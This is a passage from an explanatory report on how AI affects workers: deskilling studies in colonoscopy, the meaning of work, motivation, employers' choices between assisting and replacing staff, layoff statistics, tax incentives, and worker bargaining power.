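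The main evidence that people who work with AI can lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. Four Polish clinics introduced such software in late 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. The 19 doctors had almost 28 years' experience on average, so they had already learned to find adenomas without AI.

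Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the software and were less attentive without it. But they compared two periods rather than randomly choosing which doctors would use AI, and the number of colonoscopies also rose between those periods, from 795 to 1,382, because Poland suspended its screening programme and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that busier or more tired doctors might also find fewer adenomas. He doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may only have changed their habits.

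The results with AI also cast doubt on whether lost skill explains the fall in unaided detection. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before the software was introduced. If they had only become worse at working without AI, the rate with AI should have been at least as high as before. The lower rates both with and without AI suggest that the patients or the workload had changed. However, the smaller fall with AI could be due to chance, and doctors who search less carefully might do worse even with the software. The fall in unaided detection remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but that adjustment can't account for how rushed the doctors were.

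A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
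| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors did better only while they had AI. Neither group clearly gained or lost skill afterwards. But the estimates are imprecise, and the experienced doctors' performance could have fallen by about 5 percentage points, almost as much as in the Polish study. The trial also had no comparison group of beginners who never used AI. Its less experienced doctors had well over a year of extra practice by the end. If they would normally have improved in that time, AI may have slowed their learning.

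Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss might therefore be a lapse of attention that fades once doctors stop using AI.

Longer studies are also fairly reassuring. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* reports that a three-year study at one centre by Okumura and colleagues found no decline in performance in examinations without AI, and that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better. But the research team included developers of the software. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI did better when they later worked independently, but it studied only six people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct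 evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Budzyń and two colleagues have since described their own work as generating hypotheses rather than reaching firm conclusions.

### Practice, mistakes and feedback

The simplest explanation for most of these results is that people learn by doing the difficult part of a task and finding out whether they got it right. AI that does the difficult part for them takes away that practice. The support staff still got practice because they ran every conversation and saw how each customer responded. They also got to try out their best colleagues' replies, which their weekly coaching session had given them little chance to do.

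In a letter about the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that losing practice isn't always bad, because doctors whose software reliably finds growths can pay more attention to other things, such as making sure they see the whole bowel. They think this shift in attention becomes unsafe only if hospitals let doctors lose the skills they need when the software fails or misleads them. They recommend regular sessions with AI switched off, and separate checks on how well doctors do with and without it.

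The loss is probably most serious for beginners, who have no earlier skill to recover, unlike a doctor who has let a habit slip. Many professions train people on simple work that AI can now do, such as summarising case files or fixing minor bugs. Suppose a junior lawyer needs to check 1,000 contracts before she can reliably spot a bad clause. At ten a day, that takes 100 working days. If AI checks eight of the ten and she learns nothing from those, it takes 500 working days, or about two years. But if she checks all ten herself and then compares her answers with the AI's, she gets immediate feedback on every contract and may need fewer than 1,000.

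Employers have a reason to prefer the first arrangement, because it gets today's contracts done sooner. The problem comes later, when the firm needs someone who can tell that the AI has missed a clause. As hiring falls in occupations exposed to AI, people who can't get a junior job don't get even the two contracts a day.

In medicine, there is still little evidence on beginners. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combined five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and found that less experienced doctors detected more adenomas with AI. This does not show how well doctors who train with AI will work without it, which the review identifies as the priority for future research.

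### What the skill is worth

A worker can become more skilled without earning more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual pay, but managers told them that bonuses for meeting targets, such as the number of chats an hour, made up 20% to 40% of typical take-home pay. A recruit with the tool could therefore earn more straight away without learning anything, though the company might raise the targets if everyone began to meet them.

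More experienced staff could earn less even if they kept all their skill. When someone with two months' experience and AI performs as well as someone with more than six months and no AI, the employer has less reason to pay for experience. The best performers' chats also helped train the tool that spread their methods to everyone else. Autor and Thompson similarly argue that pay falls when a technology lets more people do the expert part of a job.

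The ability to check AI's work could instead become more valuable if AI still makes mistakes that people can catch and fewer juniors learn to catch them. The programmers who worked without AI were better at this afterwards. But if AI becomes reliable enough to find its own mistakes, employers may pay little extra for that skill, much as passengers now pay little extra for a driver who has memorised London.

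## Does AI make employment more or less meaningful?

A programmer may enjoy tracking down bugs more than any other part of her job. If AI finds them first, she could keep her job and salary but care less about the work. Another programmer might be glad never to look for a bug again. Few studies of AI at work measure meaning directly, so much of the evidence is about closely related things, such as motivation, autonomy and life satisfaction.

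### What makes work meaningful

Work is meaningful if the person doing it finds it significant and worth doing. In *The Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence (AI) For Meaningful Work*, Bankins and Formosa (2023) point out that meaningfulness involves both how the worker feels about the work and whether it really is worthwhile. Someone who loves designing misleading advertisements may find the work significant even though it does no good. Surveys can only measure how workers feel.

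Philosophers' standard example of meaningless work is the punishment of Sisyphus, who had to roll a rock up a mountain again and again. The work was simple, it helped nobody, and he didn't choose it. Researchers mostly trace meaning to the opposite conditions. People tend to find work meaningful if it benefits others, lets them decide how to do it (autonomy), and uses their skills (competence). Recognition and good relations with colleagues and customers also help. Smids, Nyholm and Berkers note in *Robots in the Workplace* that meaningful work raises job satisfaction and wellbeing, and that some people argue for a right to it.

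Even simple work can have a purpose. Bankins and Formosa cite research on NASA, where leaders described the agency's goals so well that cleaners felt they were helping to put a man on the moon.

Researchers usually measure meaning by asking people how true a set of statements about their work is. The Work and Meaning Inventory, which the psychologist Michael Steger and colleagues published in 2012, has ten statements, including "I have found a meaningful career", "I view my work as contributing to my personal growth" and "My work really makes no difference to the world". Agreeing with the last one lowers the score. Large surveys of working conditions usually have room for only one or two questions about meaning, such as whether people feel they do useful work.

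Most people think their work is useful. *Socially Useless Jobs* (Dur and van Lent, 2019) used surveys of about 100,000 workers in 47 countries and found that 8% thought their job was useless to society, while another 17% had doubts. Outsiders can misjudge which jobs are meaningful. In a study by Soffia, Wood and Burchell, 94% of people in jobs that sociologists had described as useless or alienating found their work meaningful. So AI could take meaning away from many people, including some whose jobs look dull.

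People vary in how much they care about meaning. In a study by Hu and Hirsh, people would accept an average of $32,666 a year for a meaningful job but wanted $52,498 for a meaningless one. In a German experiment, only people who already considered meaning very important would work for less if the work was meaningful. *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI* (2023) reviews the wider literature and concludes that the link between work and meaning is much less clear than people commonly think.

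### Having a job compared with having the money

If AI replaced large numbers of workers, governments could in principle make up their lost pay. Comparing people with and without jobs isn't enough to show what else those workers would lose, because the unemployed have less money and may have been unhappier to begin with. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial that avoided both problems. It took place among Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, who can't legally work there.

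The trial included 745 people in 149 blocks of the camps. For eight weeks, everyone answered a short weekly survey and received some money. In randomly chosen blocks, participants also had a part-time job that took about two and a half hours a day. They walked around their block four times a day and recorded what 15 of their neighbours were doing, using picture sheets that required no reading. The researchers told them that aid organisations would use the data to improve services.

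| Group | Weekly payment | Work | Wellbeing compared with the first group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small payment | 50 taka ($0.60) | none | – |
| Cash | 450 taka ($5.30) | none | +0.06 (could be chance) |
| Job | about 450 taka | about three days a week | +0.21 |

The wellbeing index combines depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, social contact, sense of control and sense of stability. Since the cash and job groups received the same amount of money, the 0.15 difference between them is the effect of the job apart from its pay. People with the job also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, which they couldn't have done just to please the researchers. Their depression scores improved more than those of Rohingya mothers who received a year of weekly counselling in a separate trial.

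When the eight weeks ended, Hussam and colleagues offered the job group one more week of work at various wages. About two-thirds were willing to do it for nothing. More than half of the group chose unpaid work over earning 200 taka, roughly the average refugee's savings, for answering a short survey.

The clearest change was that people with a job thought they were more valuable to their families. This was mostly true of men, who felt more valuable with the job and less valuable with cash alone. Women felt more valuable with either. Doing the work mattered too, since wellbeing fell with each day since a person had last worked. The job doesn't seem to have helped by relieving boredom, because people who had been more idle before didn't gain more. A calendar of work days, meant to give people's weeks some structure, also made no difference.

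This is strong evidence that a job can benefit people in ways that its pay doesn't, but the benefit may not be the same elsewhere. The refugees had few other ways to be useful, and their job was short and undemanding, with no risk of dismissal. They also knew about the other groups, so some people in the cash group may have been disappointed not to get a job. An office worker who loses a job to AI might find purpose in caring for relatives or volunteering, but might also miss a long career far more than a refugee misses an eight-week job.

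*Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (Scripter, 2026) examines a common reply to worries about AI and meaning, which is that people can get what work gives them from other, often better, activities. The trial is evidence against the simplest version of this reply, because money and free time alone did little for the refugees' wellbeing. It doesn't show how people would fare if their society had other respected ways to contribute.

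### Robots and early AI

Industrial robots provide a longer record than generative AI of how machines change work. In *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination*, Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev (2023) combined surveys of workers in 2010, 2015 and 2021 with data on the growth in robots per worker in 14 industries and 20 European countries. They estimate that doubling this growth lowers workers' sense of meaning by 0.9% and their autonomy by 1%.

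These effects are small, but robot use has grown several-fold in many industries. Nikolova and colleagues calculate that meaning would fall by 6.8% if food manufacturers increased their use of robots 7.5-fold to match the car industry. They seem to have multiplied the 0.9% loss from one doubling by 7.5. But a 7.5-fold increase is about three doublings, so if each doubling has the same effect, the loss would be less than 3%.

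Industries that adopt many robots differ from others in many ways, so Nikolova and colleagues used an instrumental variable, the method that Llanos-Paredes and Frey applied to Google Translate. That makes their estimates better evidence of cause and effect than a simple correlation, as long as the instrument affected people's work only through robots.

Only people with repetitive tasks lost autonomy. People who worked with computers, and so had more control over the machines, lost none. The loss of meaning was more widespread, and mostly didn't depend on people's tasks, skills, age or sex.

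The same robot can also affect coworkers differently. Nikolova and colleagues describe a hospital pharmacy, studied by Barrett and others in 2012, that installed a robot to store and dispense drugs. The pharmacists got medicines faster and had more time to advise patients, which made their work more interesting. Their assistants, who used to know where every drug belonged, now just loaded the robot, which determined where each item went. The technicians gained status because the robot often jammed and only they had permission to fix it, even though some assistants knew how. A survey that averaged the three groups might have shown no change.

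Robots might make people less happy at work because workers fear for their jobs or because the remaining work is dull. In Norway, Schwabe and Castellacci found that robots made workers more afraid of being replaced, which lowered their job satisfaction. But in American and European data, Gorny and Woodard found that people in easily automated occupations were less satisfied because their work was monotonous and had little meaning, not because they feared losing it. If so, some of the jobs most at risk already offered little meaning.

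Early AI had no clear effect of this kind. Giuntella, Konig and Stella (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers*, followed German workers from 2000 to 2020 and compared those in occupations with more and less exposure to AI. Trends in the two groups were similar before AI became widely available, and AI did no sizeable harm to wellbeing or mental health afterwards. Health may even have improved, perhaps because jobs became less physically demanding. An earlier draft, Giuntella, König and Stella (2023), had reported that exposed workers became less satisfied with their lives and jobs and more worried about job security, so the result seems to depend on details of the analysis. The data also end two years before ChatGPT's release, so few people in exposed occupations would have used AI to write, design or program.

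### Motivation after using a chatbot

Generative AI can do the parts of a task that many people find most interesting. Suqing Wu and colleagues tested how this affects motivation in four experiments with more than 3,500 people. Participants did ordinary office tasks, such as writing a performance review or an email. Some used ChatGPT for one task and then did another without it, while others did both without it (Fortune, 2025).

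The researchers summarise their results in *Gen AI Makes People More Productive—and Less Motivated*, reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership. ChatGPT improved the work, making performance reviews, for example, longer, more analytical and more helpful in tone. But when people moved on to a task without AI, their motivation was 11% lower on average and their boredom 20% higher. People who worked without AI throughout showed little change.

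People felt less in control while they were using ChatGPT. Their sense of control returned when they worked alone, but their enjoyment didn't. Wu and colleagues think that ChatGPT had removed the demanding part of the first task, which left people less engaged. Or the second task may have seemed tedious only by comparison with the first. The experiments are good evidence that AI caused the drop in enjoyment, but not that it would last. Someone who uses AI all day would rarely face that contrast, and the tasks were too short to show how people feel about a job after months with AI.

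The amount of creative work people keep also seems to matter. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2026) examines different ways to divide writing between a person and AI. Several saved time, but writers could be less satisfied and produce worse work if they had only a passive role in the early creative stage. The harm may be greater for better writers, who presumably have more to contribute at that stage.

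One widely quoted finding that seems to support the same idea is unreliable. In a 2024 paper, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported that an AI tool helped scientists at a large company discover many more materials, but that 82% of them were less satisfied because it took over the creative part of their work. MIT disowned the paper in May 2025, saying it had no confidence in the data or the results. Articles that cite the 82% figure have no other evidence for it.

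### Which tasks people want to give up

Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford University asked 1,500 US workers about 844 tasks in 104 occupations for *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025). Workers favoured automating 46% of the tasks, even after thinking about job losses and how much they enjoyed the work. Their most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, workers favoured automating only about 17% of tasks. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI.

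Claude users have similar hopes. In spring 2026, Anthropic asked them what they wanted an economy shaped by AI to look like in ten years. Over half hoped for some form of collaboration with AI, careers that still matter or new kinds of work. Just over half hoped AI would take over the tedious parts of their jobs and leave them more free time. These answers don't cover workers who avoid AI, and they reflect what users hope for rather than what is happening.

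People may also not realise how a tedious task benefits them. Few office workers would say that answering colleagues' routine questions is a task they most want to keep, but if a chatbot answers those questions, colleagues have one less reason to stop by. To know whether people miss such tasks, we would have to study workers after they hand them over.

### Satisfaction and loneliness among AI users

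People who use AI for more of their work tend to be slightly more satisfied with their lives, but also slightly lonelier. Bather, Cuevas and colleagues (2026), in *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress*, analysed a US Census Bureau survey of 6,238 employed adults from March 2026. The survey asked which of 11 kinds of task, such as writing, coding and customer support, people had used AI for.

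The researchers compared people who differed by one standard deviation, or about three tasks, in the number of tasks they used AI for. The heavier users' life satisfaction was 0.11 standard deviations higher, a small difference. They were also 13% more likely to feel lonely at least sometimes, a gap of roughly 3 percentage points given that about 26% of all workers felt lonely that often. AI use had no clear link with serious psychological distress.

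These are correlations from a single survey, so we can't tell whether AI caused either difference. About 42% of AI users lived in households earning at least $150,000, compared with 17% of non-users. Bather and colleagues adjusted for income, occupation and working from home, but AI users may also differ in ambition or confidence. The link with loneliness is especially fragile, because it became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for education, income and region. AI could make people lonelier by giving them fewer reasons to consult colleagues, but lonely people might also use chatbots more often.

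*Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit* (2026), a European study of more than 8,000 employees, found a weak link in the other direction. People with more exposure to AI at work had slightly lower life satisfaction and felt less financially secure. The study counted software that assigns work or tracks what people do, while the American survey asked only about tasks for which workers used AI themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot for ideas probably has a very different experience from a driver whose next delivery software chooses. That could explain why the results differ, though the studies also cover different countries, and the European results didn't confirm the study's theory about how AI causes strain.

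Other surveys link AI more directly to meaning. *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age* (2026) found that employees who collaborated more with AI were more engaged in their work, partly because they found it more meaningful. However, people who already liked their jobs might have been more eager to try AI. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* (2026) cites research in which employees found work more meaningful when they dealt with AI directly, took part in decisions and stayed accountable for the result.

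In Anthropic's survey, the Claude users who delegated more were more optimistic about the meaning of their work, their autonomy, their contact with other people, their pay and their job security. They may just be keener on AI, and they can choose which tasks to keep, unlike an employee whose manager automates the same tasks. These are also only expectations, and few of the Danish chatbot users said AI had made them more satisfied with their jobs.

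### Why AI adds meaning to some jobs and removes it from others

Bankins and Formosa argue that the effect of AI depends on what work it leaves for people. They consider whether a person can do a complete piece of work, use and develop skills, help others, act freely and feel that they belong. The table gives their expectations for five situations:

| What AI changes | Example | Likely effect on meaning |
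|---|---|---|
| AI takes over simple tasks | Collecting information for a meeting | Little change, or better if more interesting work replaces them |
| AI takes over complex tasks | Choosing which job applicants to interview | Worse, unless equally challenging work replaces them |
| The worker manages AI | Training others to use it and explaining its results | More variety and skill, but sometimes less contact with the people the work helps |
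| The worker does routine chores for AI | Labelling data or checking images | Worse, because the work is repetitive and fragmented |
| AI helps with the worker's existing tasks | Advising an emergency operator during a call | Better, because the worker can help people more |

The hospital pharmacy fits this account well. The robot gave the pharmacists time for patients, put the technicians in charge of repairs and left the assistants with chores. Bankins and Formosa give another example of the mixed effects of managing a machine. When driverless trains replaced some metro drivers, the drivers moved into supervisory jobs with wider responsibilities but felt their work mattered less because passengers' safety no longer depended directly on them. Many people who now manage AI agents may face the same trade-off, as they take charge of more work but do less of it themselves.

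The experiments by Wu and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the account. ChatGPT helped people write better emails and reviews, which seems to fit the last row of the table, yet they felt less in control and were less motivated afterwards. Bankins and Formosa could reply that ChatGPT had taken over the complex part of the task, as in the second row. But the same event can fit either row, depending on whether we count writing a review as one task or several. The account is therefore more useful for working out how AI might affect a particular job than for predicting its effects in general.

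To predict whether AI will make a job more or less meaningful, we would first need to know which parts of the job matter most to the worker. Two translators may use the same tool for the same tasks and respond differently. One who enjoys choosing the right phrase may find the job less meaningful when it becomes correcting machine drafts, while one who mainly wants to help patients understand their doctors may be glad to help more of them.

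The evidence fits better with Bankins and Formosa's view that control matters. Robots didn't reduce the autonomy of people who worked with computers, and writers were less satisfied if they had only a passive role. Bankins and Formosa also warn that AI can monitor people so closely that they feel unable to act naturally. In a call centre, software that monitors every call may help the staff who check quality and train others, while the operators experience it as surveillance. The European survey is consistent with this, although it doesn't isolate the effect of monitoring.

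Bankins and Formosa expect people in low-paid, low-skilled jobs to get more of the chores and surveillance that come with AI, and people with interesting work to get more of the help. The robot study only partly supports this. Less skilled and less educated workers lost more autonomy, but the loss of meaning was similar across skill levels.

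## What decides whether employers use AI to assist or to replace?

At one American construction company, project managers used to phone every site each morning, ask about progress and write a daily report for clients. An AI agent now does this, and the managers spend the time discussing more important problems with clients. With the same software, the company could have given each manager more sites and employed fewer managers.

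This case comes from Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use Claude. The companies range from law firms and hedge funds to trucking companies and AI start-ups, according to Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026). The researchers chose companies for variety, and only some of those they approached took part. All were Anthropic's customers, so firms that tried AI and gave up are probably missing. Anthropic also benefits if people believe its product raises output without mass layoffs. The interviews are therefore more useful for learning how managers choose than for estimating how common each choice is.

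### More output but fewer recruits

The interviewees often said who benefited from a use of AI. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, reports that 55% of these uses raised the company's output, 19% cut its costs and 7% directly benefited employees, mostly by sparing them tedious work. Only 1% gave anyone more time off. These percentages count each use once, however much money is involved, so a system that replaces a hundred contractors counts the same as one that tidies up sales reports.

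Higher output didn't usually lead to more hiring. About two-thirds of the companies said they had hired less because of AI, while only two had eliminated a position and dismissed someone because of it. Another five had pushed out employees who refused to use AI. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that about a third of the hiring reductions came from leaving posts empty after people resigned. Most of the rest came from companies that expected to grow without the extra staff they would once have needed.

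Nobody can check how many people a company would have hired without AI. Six start-ups estimated that they would have needed, on average, four times as many staff, but some of them might never have had the money to pay them. The reductions in outsourcing are easier to verify. Nine companies had cut contracts for work such as software development, customer service and legal services, and one financial firm had dropped more than 100 overseas data and software contractors. Like the clients who stopped buying from freelancers, these companies could save money without dismissing any employees.

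### Who introduces the AI

Managers at one company introduced a tool for approving documents, hoping to double each reviewer's output and cut the number of reviewers they planned to hire the next year by more than 90%. Some reviewers now finished a document in two minutes, but others still took more than ten. Reviewers had little reason to hurry because those who worked faster were given more documents, and the managers considered handing out gift cards as an incentive.

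Managers who impose automation also tend to need help from the people whose jobs it threatens. An expert often has to write the AI's instructions and judge its output, and one employee compared cooperating with such a project to building their own coffin. Managers can use AI to put pressure on staff too. Some supervisors start the day with an AI-written report on everyone's workload and errors, and can question a person about a slow hour.

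When employees experiment with AI on their own, they choose which tasks to hand over. A quality inspector at a chemical plant, who had never programmed, used AI to build software that monitors filtration. Faisal reports that of about 100 examples of software built with AI, 80% automated tasks people had done by hand, and the rest replaced existing software. But employees may keep the benefits to themselves. One executive complained that staff hid the ten hours a week they saved because they wanted to spend them walking their dogs. A legal assistant wouldn't tell colleagues how he got such good letters from AI because he saw his method as a competitive advantage.

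These experiments can also create work for other people. Some enthusiasts sent colleagues long AI-written messages, which interviewees called "Claude grenades", and an IT team received seven pages of instructions. A law firm's operations director planned to build a recruitment dashboard with AI, then worked out that buying one for $30 to $100 a month would be cheaper than maintaining a custom one.

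The interviewees valued AI most where the company had reorganised jobs around it. Some companies combined product management, design, programming and testing in one job, so one person could develop a product from start to finish. That may make the work more interesting, but it may also let the company make the same product with fewer people. The link between reorganisation and value is only a correlation, and managers who have just reorganised a department have a reason to say it went well.

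A law firm realised that its junior lawyers would no longer learn by drafting documents, so it had them review AI drafts alongside senior lawyers. Another company decided it could do without junior analysts because executives could now query its databases themselves. That saves their salaries now, and the company may be able to hire experienced analysts from other firms later. But if enough employers do the same, there will be fewer experienced analysts to hire. Anthropic studies this problem but hasn't avoided it. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior people make up a smaller share of its technical recruits.

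### What employers report outside Anthropic's customer list

De Lima, Johnston and Malin, of the financial-data company S&P Global, combine two broader surveys of businesses. In one, 64% of organisations said they wanted AI to make processes more efficient and 59% wanted more productive employees, while only 24% wanted to reduce headcount. About 22% of AI projects aimed for a system that would eventually work without people.

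In the other survey, more firms said AI had reduced their workforce over the previous year than said it had increased it. The gap was 5 percentage points overall and 8 points among large firms. Few employers set out to cut jobs, but higher productivity can still lead to cuts where lower prices do not raise demand much.

Expectations for the next year also varied with firm size. Among large firms, the share expecting AI to reduce their workforce was 13 percentage points higher than the share expecting an increase. Small firms leaned towards an increase by 3 points and medium-sized ones by 2. De Lima and colleagues explain that small firms often use AI to take on more work, while large ones are better at putting it into operation. Large firms can also turn small savings into job cuts more easily. If AI saves a fifth of the time spent on bookkeeping, a company with fifty bookkeepers can cut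 ten jobs, but a shop with one bookkeeper still needs that person.

These figures compare numbers of firms, so they don't show how many jobs AI added or removed. They also depend on managers knowing why their workforce changed. Of the 1,200 large companies in S&P's global share index, 83% had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year before. De Lima and colleagues take this as a sign that other causes were often at least as important as AI.

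Distrust of AI may be slowing replacement. Only 16% of respondents completely trusted models from outside suppliers, down from 24% in 2023, and they thought fewer than half of the past year's AI projects were on course to pay for themselves within a year. Employers who keep people in charge for this reason could change their minds once the systems become more reliable.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

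The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. In the first 11 months of 2026, employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts, or 21% of the total, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). In all of 2025, they blamed AI for 54,836 cuts, or 5%, according to longform.social (2026). The share rose partly because employers announced 41% fewer cuts overall (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). But if the number of cuts blamed on AI had stayed at its 2025 level, the share would have risen only to about 8%.

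The monthly figures are erratic. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts in November, more than 16 times as many as in October. Makers of consumer products announced 16,807 cuts for all reasons that month, when Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. That one company's plan could explain much of the jump. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said the employers now blaming AI "are consumer products makers and insurers, not just technology companies", according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

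US employers lay off or dismiss well over 1.5 million people in a typical month, so the announcements that mention AI amount to less than 1% of the total. They could understate AI's effect, because a company doesn't announce the people it never hires. They could also overstate it, because a company that hired too many people or lost customers may prefer to tell shareholders about its AI strategy. According to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Challenger and the labour-data company Lightcast say an employer's plan should name the work AI will change. Switzer reports that the Australian software company WiseTech plans to cut about 2,000 jobs over two years, including up to half of those in product, development and customer service teams. That partly meets the test because it names the teams, but it doesn't prove that AI can do their work.

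### Whether employers have too much reason to automate

Erik Brynjolfsson argues in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that companies automate more than efficiency would justify. Replacing a worker can be efficient if software does the job better and more cheaply, even if the worker suffers, but he gives three reasons why companies go further. AI researchers have long tried to match human abilities, as in Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. Managers often find it easier to put a machine into an existing job than to invent a new way of working. Governments tax wages more heavily than capital. The "trap" is that people whom machines can replace lose bargaining power and political influence, which makes them less able to change any of this.

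Acemoglu and colleagues also blame the incentives of firms and developers, what they call a "pervasive pro-automation ideology", and path dependence, in which past investment in one kind of technology makes further investment in it more attractive. They want governments to encourage "pro-worker AI", which makes human expertise more valuable. They distinguish technologies that augment labour, augment capital, automate tasks, spread expertise or create new tasks. They consider only the last kind unambiguously good for workers, so they don't assume that a tool is pro-worker just because a person uses it.

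The tax argument is the easiest to make precise. Suppose a task costs $90 if a worker does it and $100 if software does, before tax. If taxes add 28% to the cost of labour and 5% to the cost of software, the employer's choice changes:

| | Worker | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Cost before tax | $90.00 | $100.00 |
| Tax | $25.20 | $5.00 |
| Cost to the employer | $115.20 | $105.00 |

The employer saves $10.20 by choosing the software, but the government loses $20.20 in tax, so society is $10 worse off. If both tax rates were 15%, the worker would cost $103.50 and the software $115, so the employer would choose the worker.

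The rates in the example are close to estimates for the United States. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) puts the effective tax on labour at 25.5% to 33.5% and the tax on equipment and software at about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. The true gap for AI may be smaller, because part of a subscription pays the AI company's staff, whose wages are also taxed, and because some taxes on wages pay for pensions that workers value.

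The tax gap affects the employer's choice only when people and software cost nearly the same. If the software cost $20 before tax, the employer would choose it under almost any tax system. Equal taxes would therefore mainly prevent automation that uses barely adequate machines and displaces workers without making output much cheaper. Equal taxes would do little to help a translator whose clients can get an acceptable translation for almost nothing.

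Evidence on how past tax breaks for equipment affected jobs is mixed. The United States has let manufacturers deduct the cost of new equipment sooner, which makes machines cheaper relative to workers. Curtis, Garrett and colleagues (2021) found in *Capital Investment and Labor Demand* that plants that benefited more bought more equipment and also employed more people, because lower costs let them expand. But Tuzel and Zhang (2021), in *Economic Stimulus at the Expense of Routine-Task Jobs*, found that similar breaks led firms to hire more skilled workers and, within about two years, employ fewer people in routine jobs. Neither study covers generative AI, which can also do some of the skilled work.

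### The case against steering AI away from automation

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb reply in *The Turing Transformation* that automating one person's task can open the work to many others, as digital maps did with taxi driving in London. If software could diagnose common illnesses reliably, nurses and pharmacists might treat patients who now need a doctor. Doctors could lose some of their pay advantage, while nurses and patients could gain. Allowing only software that assists doctors would protect the better-paid group. Augmentation can also widen inequality, as it did when computers made many highly educated people more productive while taking over clerks' work.

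Acemoglu and colleagues would classify the diagnostic software as spreading expertise, and worry that it makes expertise cheap. Whether that is bad depends on who had the expertise and how many people couldn't get the work or afford the service. Making expertise cheap is much easier to defend in medicine, where many patients wait for care, than in a trade whose members earn modest wages and whose customers already have as much of the service as they want.

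It may also be hard for governments to identify pro-worker tools in advance. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, draws on a critique by Gans to argue that a technology's effects depend on millions of decisions by businesses. For example, an official who inspected the construction company's agent couldn't have known whether the managers would get more time with clients or more sites. This is a strong objection to subsidies for particular tools, but it doesn't apply to taxing labour and software equally, because that doesn't require governments to judge which tools help workers.

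### When workers have a say

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia tried to cut 45 call-centre jobs, saying that a voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union took the case to the national workplace tribunal and said that calls were increasing. In August the bank admitted that it had been wrong about the jobs and let the staff keep them. The union succeeded because the bot hadn't reduced calls as the bank thought, and it might have had a much weaker case if the bot had worked.

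The 2023 agreement between the Writers Guild of America and the Hollywood studios, which ended a strike of almost five months, set rules for using AI in scriptwriting. It let a writer use AI with the studio's consent but barred studios from requiring it. Studios had to disclose any AI-generated material they gave writers, and couldn't use AI-written text to reduce a writer's credit or rights. These rules gave writers some control over how studios used AI, but the agreement didn't require studios to commission a given number of scripts. According to the guild, television writing jobs fell by 42% in the 2023–24 season, mainly for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the strike itself and cuts in spending on new series.

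Broader evidence, much of it weak, suggests that consultation and training help. In an OECD survey of manufacturing and finance in seven countries, Lane, Williams and Broecke (2023) found that workers whose employers consulted or trained them were more positive about AI's effect on their work. This may be because employers who consult their staff also treat them better in other ways.

A better study of worker power used a change in German law. Some older companies had to give workers' representatives a third of the seats on their supervisory boards, while similar companies founded after August 1994 didn't. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) found no effect on wages, but companies with worker representatives outsourced less and invested more in equipment and buildings. Giving workers a formal voice therefore needn't stop a company from buying new technology. However,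 a minority of board seats gives workers fairly little power, so the study provides little evidence about what a union that can strike would achieve.

Protection for current employees may not help people looking for their first job. *German Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2017) found that workers in industries that installed more robots were more likely to stay with their employers, although some earned less. Manufacturing jobs disappeared mainly because firms hired fewer young people. Strong unions and works councils may be one reason German firms kept their staff, but the study doesn't isolate their effect. Anthropic's customers describe a similar pattern without such institutions, so giving current workers a say may do little to prevent a fall in hiring.

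### Which remedies have evidence behind them

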